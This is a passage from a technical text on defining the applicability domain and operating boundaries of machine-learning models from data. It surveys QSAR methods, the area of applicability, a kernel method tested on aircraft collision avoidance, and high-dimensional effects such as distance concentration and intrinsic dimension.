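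For the photographs, the consortium calculated Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread over its possible values:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of value i. Applied to labels, it measures balance. In CIFAR-100, a public collection of small images, each of the 20 broad groups contains five equally large classes, and the entropy of each group is log₂ 5 = 2.32, the maximum possible. But a balanced dataset need not be representative. If 90% of the dents in service are of one type and 10% of another, a representative dataset has an entropy of 0.47, and raising it to the maximum of 1 would make the proportions wrong.

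The consortium also calculated the entropy of the pixels in each photograph. The averages were near 7 and the maxima near 8, against theoretical limits of 19.6 for the dent images and 23.9 for the lightning images, so it concluded that the images were simple. This conclusion is doubtful because the limits are the logarithms of the number of pixels, which an image could reach only if every pixel had a different value. A pixel in an ordinary greyscale image has 256 possible values, so the image's entropy cannot exceed log₂ 256 = 8, whatever its size. If the consortium used such values, as the maxima near 8 suggest, the photographs were close to the highest possible entropy. Pixel entropy also ignores where the pixels are, so the shuffled road scene from the previous section would have the same entropy as the original.

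Two other methods examined how a trained network responds to the data. One recorded which of the network's units each photograph activated, and the consortium took the results as a hint that the training and test images resembled each other. Such a resemblance doesn't show that the data represent the domain, because both sets can lack the same condition. The other method compared the regions that a network assigns to different classes. The lightning data contain only one class, so there was nothing to compare, and the consortium called the results inconclusive.

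The consortium's results were weakest for speech. It converted recordings into embeddings, lists of numbers produced by a pretrained network, to compare them by distance, but got no helpful results. A more useful approach was to have an expert state the expected distribution and then check it against the data, for example by counting recordings and speaking time for men and women, separately for pilots and controllers. This approach returns to declared attributes. It works for speech as well as for tables if someone has labelled the recordings, but it detects only imbalances that the expert thought to look for.

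The consortium called its results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods, but no method isolated even a subset of the influence factors, largely because most were designed for other purposes. A developer therefore cannot tell from a poor score whether to collect more data, correct the labels or change the sampling. The consortium recommends combining several methods and having experts interpret the results. It also recommends using the ODD to guide data collection, then using the trained model's errors to find where the data still fall short.

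## Fitting a boundary around data with few dimensions

Developers can use coverage checks to find conditions missing from their data, but a monitor in operation has to accept or reject one input at a time. If the input consists of a few measured quantities, developers can fit a boundary around the training examples and reject inputs outside it. The simplest methods set a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, and the most flexible draw curved boundaries that follow the data closely. Flexible methods require fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but they have more settings to choose.

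Chemists have a formal requirement to define such a boundary. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from descriptors, numbers that characterise the molecule. In November 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted five principles for validating these models. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", the region in which its predictions are considered reliable. This domain matters in European law because REACH, the chemicals regulation in force since 2007, allows QSAR predictions where experimental data are insufficient, provided the user can justify the model's validity.

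In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) reviewed the classical methods and tested them on two models that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. Each model used five descriptors and 378 training compounds, a typical scale for the methods in this section.

### Ranges and hulls

The simplest boundary is a box. A new input x passes if

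aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every parameter j,

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the smallest and largest values of parameter j in the training data. These limits resemble the ranges in an operational design domain, except that they come from the data and not from a decision about what the system is for. The box assumes that the data fill it evenly. It therefore ignores correlations between parameters and any empty region inside.

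A bounding box can include a lot of empty space. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses a test shape in which the true region is two discs of radius 1.5, centred at (−2.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 2.5), with a combined area of 14.1. The box around them runs from −4 to 4 on both axes and has an area of 64, so 78% of the area it accepts is outside the true region.

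A rotated box fits the data more tightly. Principal component analysis gives the diagonal through both discs as the main direction, and a box along that diagonal measures about 10.1 by 3, with an area of 30.2. The convex hull is slightly smaller, at 28.3, but half of it is still empty. No convex region containing both discs can be smaller than the hull, because it has to include the whole strip between them.

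Only the outermost examples determine the hull, so a single faulty record can stretch it a long way. The hull also becomes much harder to compute as the number of dimensions grows.

### Leverage

Leverage comes from regression, the fitting of a line or plane to data. For a straight line fitted to n training values with mean x̄, the leverage of a query x is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

With several descriptors, the formula becomes h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the matrix with one training example per row. The average leverage of the training examples is p/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters. The usual warning value is three times that average, 3p/n. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026) writes it as 3(p + 1)/n, where p is instead the number of descriptors. The two versions agree if the model has one fitted parameter per descriptor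 plus a constant.

Suppose the training values are the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Their mean is 10.5 and the sum in the denominator is 665. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and a constant, so the warning value is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3. If the training values are instead the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and from 31 to 40, the warning value is unchanged, but the mean is 20.5 and the sum is 4,665.

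| Training values | Query | Within the range and hull? | Leverage (limit 0.3) | Distance to the nearest training value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 10.5 | Yes | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 20 | 22 | No | 0.249 | 2 |
| 1 to 20 | 25 | No | 0.366 | 5 |
| 1 to 10 and 31 to 40 | 20.5 | Yes | 0.050 | 10.5 |
| 1 to 10 and 31 to 40 | 50 | No | 0.237 | 10 |

Leverage is more lenient than the range at the edges, since it lets 22 through and flags only 25. In the data with a gap, the query at 20.5 gets the lowest leverage possible, although the nearest training value is 10.5 away. The range and the hull accept it too. (With a single parameter they are the same thing.)

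The low leverage at 20.5 is correct if, as leverage assumes, the true relationship is a straight line with random noise of variance σ². The variance of the fitted line at x is then σ²h(x), and data on both sides of the gap fix the line's position very well at 20.5. But if the true relationship bends between 10 and 31, the training data contain no sign of the bend, and the leverage is still 0.05. Leverage therefore measures how precisely the data determine a model whose form is known to be right.

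That limits the use of leverage with machine learning, where developers choose flexible models because they do not know the form. Sahigara and colleagues state that leverage applies only to regression models. They used the closely related Mahalanobis distance instead, which measures how far a query lies from the mean of the data, accounting for correlations and the spread in each direction. Both measures can miss empty regions within the data. For the two discs, a leverage limit of 3p/n with three fitted parameters encloses an ellipse with an area of about 68, larger than the original box, and leverage is lowest at the empty point midway between the discs.

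### Distance to the nearest examples

To find the gap, a method has to compare the query with individual examples and not with a summary of them all. The simplest rule accepts x if

min ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ r,

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance from x to training example i and the minimum is over all examples. The accepted region is then the Devroye–Wise estimator from the first section. In both sets of training values above, each value has a neighbour 1 away. If r is 1, the rule rejects 20.5.

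It also rejects 22 and 50, which leverage accepted. Whether it is better to reject them depends on the model. A straight line fitted to the values from 1 to 20 may well hold at 22. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts a constant value beyond the last training value, so it fails wherever the true relationship continues to rise or fall.

A common variant averages the distances to the k nearest examples, so that the decision does not rest on a single record. Both versions assume that distance reflects differences that are relevant to the model. If one parameter is in metres and another in kilometres, the one in metres dominates the distance unless the developer rescales them. The method also needs a threshold, and Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules in the literature for choosing one. They tried several thresholds, including the largest distance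 within the training data, on both the average distance to the five nearest neighbours and the distance from the centre of the data. The distance from the centre cannot reveal the gap around 20.5, because 20.5 is the centre.

Chemists often run several methods together. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods to Evaluate Cardiotoxicity* (2024) applied five, including ranges, leverage and nearest-neighbour distance, and considered discarding a chemical only if all five placed it outside. *GenoITS*, a workflow for predicting damage to genetic material, uses four methods and counts a compound as inside if at least one accepts it. Both rules reject a compound only when every method rejects it, so each combination is at least as permissive as its most permissive method. In the example with the gap, the range accepts 20.5, so such a combination would keep it even though the nearest-neighbour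 distance flags it. The PFAS model combines ranges with leverage, and neither would flag it.

After twenty years of regulation, there is still no standard method for defining a model's applicability domain, and the existing methods are not used consistently. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025), which covers models of chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, found that 32 of the models, about 37%, had no explicitly defined applicability domain.

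### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists meet the same problem when, for example, they train a model on field samples from lowlands and use it to map a continent that includes mountains. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) turns nearest-neighbour distance into a procedure that sets both the scaling and the threshold. The procedure uses cross-validation, in which developers divide the training data into parts called folds and test the model on each fold after training it on the others.

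1. Rescale each predictor, such as temperature or rainfall, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model, so that differences in irrelevant predictors hardly count.
3. For a new location, find the distance to the nearest training example and divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index (DI).
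4. Calculate the DI of every training example in the same way, but ignore neighbours in its own fold.
5. Set the threshold at the largest of these values after removing outliers. A value is an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Locations with a DI up to the threshold form the area of applicability. The error estimate from cross-validation should hold inside this area but not outside it, because cross-validation tests the model only on examples at similar distances from its training data.

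For the data with a gap, the threshold depends strongly on the choice of folds. The average distance between pairs of values is 17.5. If each value is its own fold, every training value has a neighbour 1 away, so its DI and the threshold are both 0.057. The query at 20.5 has a DI of 10.5/17.5 = 0.60 and lies far outside. If the two clusters are the folds, each value's nearest neighbour in the other fold is between 21 and 30 away. The threshold rises to 1.71 and the same query is inside. The two results are compatible because they refer to different error estimates. Cross-validation between clusters tests predictions across a wide gap, which usually gives a larger error, and this is the error to expect at 20.5.

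Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks across Europe, because a simulation provides the true value at every location. They built 81 artificial response variables from real climate data and combined each with four sample sizes, from 25 to 100 locations, and three random draws of the locations. They trained random forests on 19 climate predictors. Inside the area of applicability, the prediction error matched the cross-validation error on average, but it was considerably higher outside.

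In one task with 50 training locations, the response ran from 0 to 1 and the cross-validation error was 0.08. The threshold on the DI was 0.64. The actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside, where the predictions were no longer positively correlated with the true values. Across the map, the correlation between the DI and the size of the error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the trees of the forest, a common measure of uncertainty, followed a different pattern from the true errors. Trees trained on the same examples can agree on a wrong prediction in an environment that those examples don't cover.

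A second version of this task used 500 training locations in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, most test examples had near-duplicates in the training data, so the cross-validation error was 0.019 and the area of applicability was small. With whole clusters as folds, the error was 0.036 and the area was much larger. The actual errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area.

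The threshold is partly a convention. In the paper's preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile of the training DI values, because it brought the two errors closest together on average. For the task with 50 locations, it gave a threshold of 0.59 instead of 0.64, with the same error of 0.07 inside the area. The May 2026 version of their package still uses the published rule, according to the manual on R-universe, a repository of R software.

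The method is better at drawing the boundary than at predicting the size of errors inside it. When Meyer and Pebesma used the DI to predict the error at each location inside the area, it explained only 21% of the variation on average across the simulations (R² = 0.21). They acknowledge in the preprint that the simulations were also favourable, because the climate predictors fully determined the response, so gaps in the data were the main cause of error. With real measurements, noise and missing predictors add errors unrelated to distance. They also mention a mismatch with random forests. Replacing a predictor with its logarithm changes the distances and so moves the boundary, but it leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged because the trees use only the order of the values.

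Another weakness is that the DI depends on the single nearest example, so a query near one isolated record gets the same value as a query equally far from a dense group. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many training examples lie within the threshold distance of the query. In a simulation with 100 randomly placed samples, the true error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 where the count was at least one. They report that predictions generally improved as the count increased.

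### Kernel density and the one-class support vector machine

Counting neighbours within a fixed radius is already a crude density estimate, in which an example counts fully up to the radius and not at all beyond it. Kernel density estimation replaces this sharp cut-off with a smooth bump, or kernel, on each example. For a single parameter and Gaussian kernels of width s, the estimate is

p̂(x) = (1 / (n s √(2π))) · Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2s²)).

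The developer then calculates the density at each training example, sets the cut-off at a low percentile of these values and rejects queries whose density is below it. Sahigara and colleagues consider this one of the most advanced ways to define an applicability domain, because it can find empty regions inside the data and does not assume that the data follow a standard distribution.

The accepted region depends heavily on the width. In the data with a gap, a width of 2 gives a density of about 0.00000002 at 20.5, far below the lowest density at any training value, 0.030, so a cut-off can accept all the training values and still reject the middle of the gap. With a width of 15, the density at 20.5 is 0.0161, which is above the lowest density at any training value, 0.0135, so a cut-off that accepts all the training values also accepts the middle of the gap. If the width is too small, the accepted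 region breaks up into separate pieces around the individual examples.

The one-class support vector machine also uses kernels, but it fits the boundary directly. This is the method of Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, whose search for a "simple" region came up in the first section. It accepts x if

Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ,

where k is a kernel, usually a Gaussian bump without the normalising factor. The weights wᵢ add up to one, and none may exceed 1/(νn). The fitting procedure chooses the weights and the cut-off ρ, and the developer chooses ν, which caps the share of training examples left outside. Examples well inside the region get a weight of zero, so only those on or beyond the boundary determine its shape. If ν is 1, every weight has to equal 1/n, and the sum is the kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. The method assumes that the kernel width and ν suit the data. Developers have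 little to check this against, because they have no examples from outside the region.

Christensen and colleagues compared these methods on regions with known borders. Each method received 1,000 examples from inside the region and then scored 100,000 points from a box twice as wide. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted points that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of inside points that the method accepts. A score of 1 means that every inside point ranks above every outside point.

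| Method | Square with a corner cut off | Ring | Two discs | Curved band | Five-dimensional region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Kernel density | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |

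The hull works well on the one convex shape among the two-dimensional regions and badly on the two discs and the curved band. The one-class support vector machine is excellent on the discs but hardly better than the hull on the curved band. A kernel too wide to follow the bend would explain this. Christensen and colleagues had to choose the settings by a criterion that used only the training examples, and it evidently gave poor settings for this shape. Kernel density is at or near the top in two dimensions and drops to 0.692 in five dimensions. Nearest-neighbour distance is never the best of these four methods, but it has no serious failure.

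### A kernel on every recorded condition

Christensen and colleagues also propose a kernel method for safety-related systems whose operating conditions experts cannot fully write down. It derives an operational design domain from recorded data, and the order of the records does not affect the result.

The developers first divide the records into those from acceptable conditions and those from conditions that the system must exclude, if they have any. They set some acceptable records aside for choosing the threshold. Among the rest, they merge records that are indistinguishable at the resolution of the instruments. Without this step, repeated records would distort the boundary. In one trial, duplicates reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free region to 0.685, and merging restored it to 0.936. (Overlap here means the area that two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together.)

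Next, each remaining record xᵢ gets a Gaussian kernel

aᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² / vᵢⱼ),

where the sum is over the parameters j and vᵢⱼ is the squared width of the kernel along parameter j. The kernel equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined value, called the affinity, is

A(x) = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ(x)),

where Π means the product over all records. This is the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. Two kernels with a value of 0.5 at the same point give an affinity of 0.75, and three give 0.875. Unlike a plain sum, the affinity never exceeds 1.

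The widths come from the distances between neighbouring records. Let d̃ be the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, N the number of records, and dᵢⱼ the distance between record i and its nearest neighbour along parameter j. Leaving out a tiny lower limit that keeps the calculation stable, the squared width is

vᵢⱼ = (ln N) · d̃² · exp(−dᵢⱼ / d̃).

Records in dense areas get wide kernels, which bridge the gaps to their neighbours, while isolated records get narrow ones. With 1,000 records and a single parameter, a record whose neighbour is at the median distance gets a width of about 1.6 d̃, and one whose neighbour is five times as far away gets about 0.2 d̃. Many adaptive density estimates instead widen the kernels where data are sparse. Narrowing them is cautious, since a lone record is evidence only for conditions very close to it.

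For the training values from 1 to 20, every width is about 1.05. The affinity is 0.996 at 10.5 and 0.18 at 22. In the data with a gap, the affinity at 20.5 is practically zero.

If the developers know of bad points, they set a maximum affinity for them, such as 0.01. The software finds the bad point with the highest affinity and the kernel that contributes most to it, then multiplies that kernel's squared widths by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of one half, a kernel value of 0.4 at the bad point drops to 0.16. The software repeats this until every bad point meets the limit, and Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends. In their synthetic trials, at most 5% of the good test points that had passed before this adjustment failed after it.

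Finally, the developers use the records they set aside to choose the affinity threshold for a given false exclusion rate. This procedure is called conformal calibration.

On the test shapes in the table above, the method scores 0.992, 0.990, 0.985, 0.970 and 0.856, almost the same as nearest-neighbour distance. The kernels therefore separate inside from outside no better than a much simpler calculation. The method does add a procedure for setting the widths and the threshold, and a way to use known bad points.

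### A test on aircraft collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues also applied the method to two experimental components of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance family whose drone version appeared in the previous section. They had 622,110 recorded states for the component that advises on vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the one that advises on horizontal manoeuvres. Each component's intended domain was known from earlier research, so they could check the derived boundary against it, using a million test points per component. They drew half of these points evenly from ranges slightly wider than the declared ones and made the other half by adding random noise to recorded states.

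| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test points inside the known domain | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Threshold for a 10% false exclusion rate | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold tested | 0.633 | 0.655 |

Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold, so nearly everything the method accepted was inside the known domain. But at the calibrated thresholds it rejected 41% of the valid points for the vertical component and 54% for the horizontal one. These rates are higher than the 10% false exclusion rate because that rate refers to new inputs that resemble the records, while the test points were spread over the domain, including large parts that the recorded states never visit. Lowering the threshold barely helps the vertical component, because its recall cannot rise above 0.633 without more data from the unvisited parts.

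A second experiment tested whether the method could leave a hole. The researchers excluded states in the vertical domain where the aircraft are within 300 ft of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They built the boundary from the remaining records and tested it on held-out points from the excluded region.

| Method | Excluded points wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
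| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| Kernel method | 4.2% |
| Kernel method with known bad points | 0.55% |

The hull fails because permitted states surround the excluded region. The kernel method avoids most of that region because no good records lie there. Supplying the bad records as well reduces the remaining errors by 87%. In the version the researchers describe in detail, with 20,000 good records and 62,192 bad ones, this took 4,389 adjustments to 235 kernels.

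The improvement to 0.55% applies to a hazard that the developers already knew about and had sampled densely. Christensen and colleagues point out that the adjustment controls the affinity only at the bad points supplied, so an unsafe region with no such points may remain inside the boundary. Two inequalities describe the known hazard region exactly, so a rule of the kind described earlier for declared domains would exclude all of it without any data. Supplying bad points is more useful when engineers have recorded failures but cannot write down the condition that connects them.

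### From two dimensions to five

The default widths suit two dimensions better than five. With 1,000 records, the default multiplies the median neighbour distance by √(ln 1,000), or about 2.6. Enlarging a ball by that factor increases its volume about 7 times in two dimensions and about 125 times in five. Each point in five dimensions is therefore within reach of many more kernels, and their small contributions add up. For example, a hundred kernels with a value of 0.01 each give an affinity of 0.63.

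In the five-dimensional test region, a threshold of 0.5 therefore accepted 86% of the points outside the region. The overlap between the accepted region and the true one was at most 0.029 with the default multiplier and reached 0.591 with a multiplier of 1. Christensen and colleagues tried a correction that shrinks the widths as the number of dimensions grows. It raised the overlap to between 0.217 and 0.289 but made the result worse for the ring when there were only 100 records. They leave finding the right correction to future work.

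The ranking of points was affected much less. Across all settings, the area under the precision–recall curve stayed between 0.825 and 0.909, so inside points still tended to have higher affinities than outside points. The informative thresholds had moved very close to 1, so a fixed affinity such as 0.5 does not mean the same thing in different datasets. Calibrating the threshold on held-out records corrects for this. In trials that included the five-dimensional region, the actual false exclusion rate stayed between 9.85% and 10.35% for a target of 10%.

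Correlated parameters reduce accuracy further, because each kernel stretches only along the axes. For a narrow diagonal band with 100 records, allowing the kernels to tilt raised the overlap from 0.187 to 0.261. With 1,000 records, the overlap reached 0.808 without tilting.

### Dense data and safe operation

All of these methods describe where the training examples are. Christensen and colleagues caution that their boundary shows where operational data are dense, "not which operating conditions are safe". A dangerous condition is inside the boundary if pilots often flew in it, while a safe condition that nobody recorded is outside. The researchers regard the boundary as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, to be used alongside expert judgement.

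Developers also cannot use a domain derived from the data to find out what the data lack. In the collision-avoidance test, the researchers needed an independent description of the vertical domain to see that the records left out more than a third of it.

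## What changes when inputs have thousands of dimensions

The simple boundaries suit inputs with a few parameters, and the kernel method of Christensen and colleagues needed adjusting even for inputs with five. A small photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. With that many dimensions, cells, distances and hulls behave very differently than they do in two or three.

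### Empty cells and slow estimates

The most direct way to describe where data lie is to divide each axis into ten intervals and record which cells contain examples. With d axes there are 10^d cells, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 could occupy at most half the cells in five dimensions and 0.0005% in ten. Coarser cells hardly help, because recording each of an image's 3,072 values only as dark or bright still gives about 10^925 cells.

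A density estimate can fill in empty cells by assuming that the density changes smoothly. For a density with two continuous derivatives, the mean squared error of a well-tuned kernel estimate falls in proportion to

n^(−4/(4+d)),

where n is the number of examples. No other method can guarantee a faster rate for every density of this smoothness. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1+d/4) times as much data.

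| Dimensions | Cells, with ten intervals per axis | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 10^10 | 11 times |
| 100 | 10^100 | 67 million times |
| 3,072 | 10^3,072 | 3 × 10^231 times |

### Nearest and farthest neighbours

Methods based on distance don't need to fill the space, but they do need distances to vary. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that under certain conditions they hardly do. Let D be the distance from a query to a randomly drawn example. If, for some positive power p,

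var(Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ]) → 0 as d grows,

then for any fixed number of examples and any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest example is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. In words, all the examples end up almost equally far from the query if the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average.

Coordinates drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 meet the condition. The squared difference between two such coordinates has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180, so the squared distance between two points with d coordinates has a mean of d/6 and a relative variance of 1.4/d. With 3,072 coordinates, two random points are typically 22.6 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

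The theorem doesn't cover how quickly this happens, so Beyer and colleagues simulated it with a million examples. In one dimension, the farthest example was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. This ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude at ten dimensions, and it was 4 at 20 dimensions. In one simulation, the ratio fell almost as it did for independent coordinates even though every coordinate was correlated with every other.

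The condition fails if the data and the queries have few degrees of freedom. Points on a flat plane behave like two-dimensional data however many coordinates describe them. It can also fail if the data form tight clusters and each query falls inside one, because the examples in that cluster are much closer to the query than the rest. Real images lie somewhere in between. Beyer and colleagues tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours, and found that for 15% of queries, at least half the dataset lay within three times the distance to the nearest image.

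A monitor can still work despite some of this, because it doesn't have to identify the nearest example, only to place unfamiliar inputs farther from the data than ordinary ones. Whether they are farther depends on how the difference is spread over the coordinates. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, suppose one coordinate of an ordinary input changes to 2, far outside the training range. The input's typical distance from the training examples rises by about 0.05, which is less than the 0.09 by which this distance normally varies between ordinary inputs. A simple range check would catch the fault, but a distance threshold would probably miss it. Now suppose every coordinate rises by 0.1, as if the picture were slightly brighter. The distance rises by 0.67, and the threshold rejects the input although its content is the same. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, but there too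 a slight change to every pixel can affect the distance more than a small but important object does.

### New points outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. It cites a theorem from *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull of N others tends to 0 as d grows if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 10^13.

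The threshold is a valid minimum, but exceeding it does not ensure that a typical new point falls inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies beyond 99.3% of the radius. If a new point lies at that distance, a flat cut through it, at right angles to the line from the centre, leaves less than 10^−95 of the volume on the far side. The point is outside the hull if no training example lies beyond the cut, and a set of 10^13 examples practically never includes one there. At around 2^(d/2) examples, the first few examples fall inside the hull of the others, but a typical new point is still outside. For Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, the same argument gives a minimum of about 10^23 examples.

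Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (over a million photographs). They kept only some of the pixel values, either by cropping to the centre or by smoothing and shrinking the image. The share of test images inside the training hull fell roughly exponentially as they kept more values, and became negligible well before they reached the full image size.

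Replacing pixels with a network's internal features did not prevent this. The researchers took 512 features per image, from a random projection or from ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-34, and randomly selected some of them. With 10 features, between 81% and 95% of test images were inside the hull, depending on the dataset and the representation. With 30 features, only between 0% and 22% were.

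In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, however, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found that most test samples do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. He also found that accuracy was more closely related to how close a sample was to the training data than to whether it lay inside the hull. Both results count against using the hull as a boundary. In pixel space it would reject nearly every ordinary image, and in the last hidden layer, where it would accept most of them, distance is a better guide to whether the model will be right.

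A bounding box around thousands of varied photographs accepts almost any image, including random noise, because nearly every pixel is almost black in some photographs and almost white in others.

### The Gaussian shell

Samples from a standard Gaussian gather around the peak of the density in one dimension, but lie far from it in 1,000 dimensions. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. This sum averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, so 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre, around a radius of √1,000 ≈ 31.6.

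The density is still highest at the centre, where it is e^500 (about 10^217) times as high as at radius 31.6. But the volume at radius r grows as r^999, and the product of density and volume peaks at the shell. The distribution need not be Gaussian. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) includes a proof that the squared length divided by d tends to 1 for any independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. It also shows that the directions of different samples become nearly perpendicular. Two samples are then about √2,000 = 44.7 apart, so each is closer to the centre than to any other sample.

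This undermines the density level set as a description of the data. For a false exclusion rate of 5%, the level set is a ball with a radius of about 32.8. Nearly all samples lie close to its surface, but a monitor would accept every point inside it and give the centre the best score. One response is to use typicality tests, which check whether an input's density is close to the usual value.

### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

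Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space. Random pixel values almost never produce a recognisable image, and real images vary in a limited number of ways. The number of coordinates needed to describe this variation locally is the intrinsic dimension. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data lie on or near a smooth region, or manifold, with a low intrinsic dimension.

Most estimates use the distances between neighbours. In a region with m dimensions, the number of examples within a distance r grows as r^m. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a maximum-likelihood estimator based on this relationship. If T_j is the distance from an example to its j-th nearest neighbour, the local estimate is

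m̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 give an estimate of 1.3, while neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 12.8. The estimator thus uses distance concentration as a measurement: the more alike the distances, the higher the dimension. Single estimates are noisy, so Pope and colleagues averaged their inverses over many examples.

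Huang and colleagues also used the angles between the directions to an example's neighbours, and compared both measurements with simulated samples of known dimension. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. When a tiny amount of noise moves an image off the manifold, the model's correction points straight back towards it. They added noise to an image thousands of times, counted the independent directions among the corrections, and subtracted this count from the number of pixels to estimate the manifold's dimension.

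| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixel values | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Neighbour distances, whole datasets (Pope and colleagues) | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Five neighbour-based methods, two classes per dataset (Huang and colleagues) | 12–20 | 16–34 | 21–59 |
| Diffusion model, each digit (Stanczuk and colleagues) | 66–152 | – | – |

All the estimates are far below the number of pixel values, but they differ by a factor of ten or more for the same digits. Two tests give good evidence that the neighbour-based estimates are too low. Stanczuk and colleagues constructed images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, for which the neighbour-based maximum-likelihood method gave 34 to 40 and their own method gave 98 to 100. Pope and colleagues used an image generator with an adjustable number of free inputs, which sets an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension.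 With 10,000 images and ten neighbours, the estimate was 32.1 for 64 free inputs and 31.7 for 128. An estimate in the thirties may therefore reflect the limit of the method rather than the intrinsic dimension of the images.

The diffusion estimates are less settled than their success on artificial images suggests. Stanczuk and colleagues report the highest estimate they found for each digit, which was 152 for the digit 9. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) follows their approach closely but reports 104. A newer diffusion-based estimator, FLIPD, uses the rate at which the density changes as noise increases. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) point out in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that its original proof covered only flat manifolds, an assumption they consider highly unrealistic.

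Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension can disagree widely even when the answer is obvious. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in lighting and two camera settings, so the dimension should be 3, but eight methods gave values from 3.5 to 25.7. Estimates also depend on how the images are prepared. When Huang and colleagues standardised the contrast of ImageNet's koala pictures, one estimate rose from 24.9 to 72.2.

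### What a lower dimension restores

Images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, which helps to explain why networks can learn from them at all. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds. The classifiers needed more examples when the pictures had more degrees of freedom, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference to the number needed.

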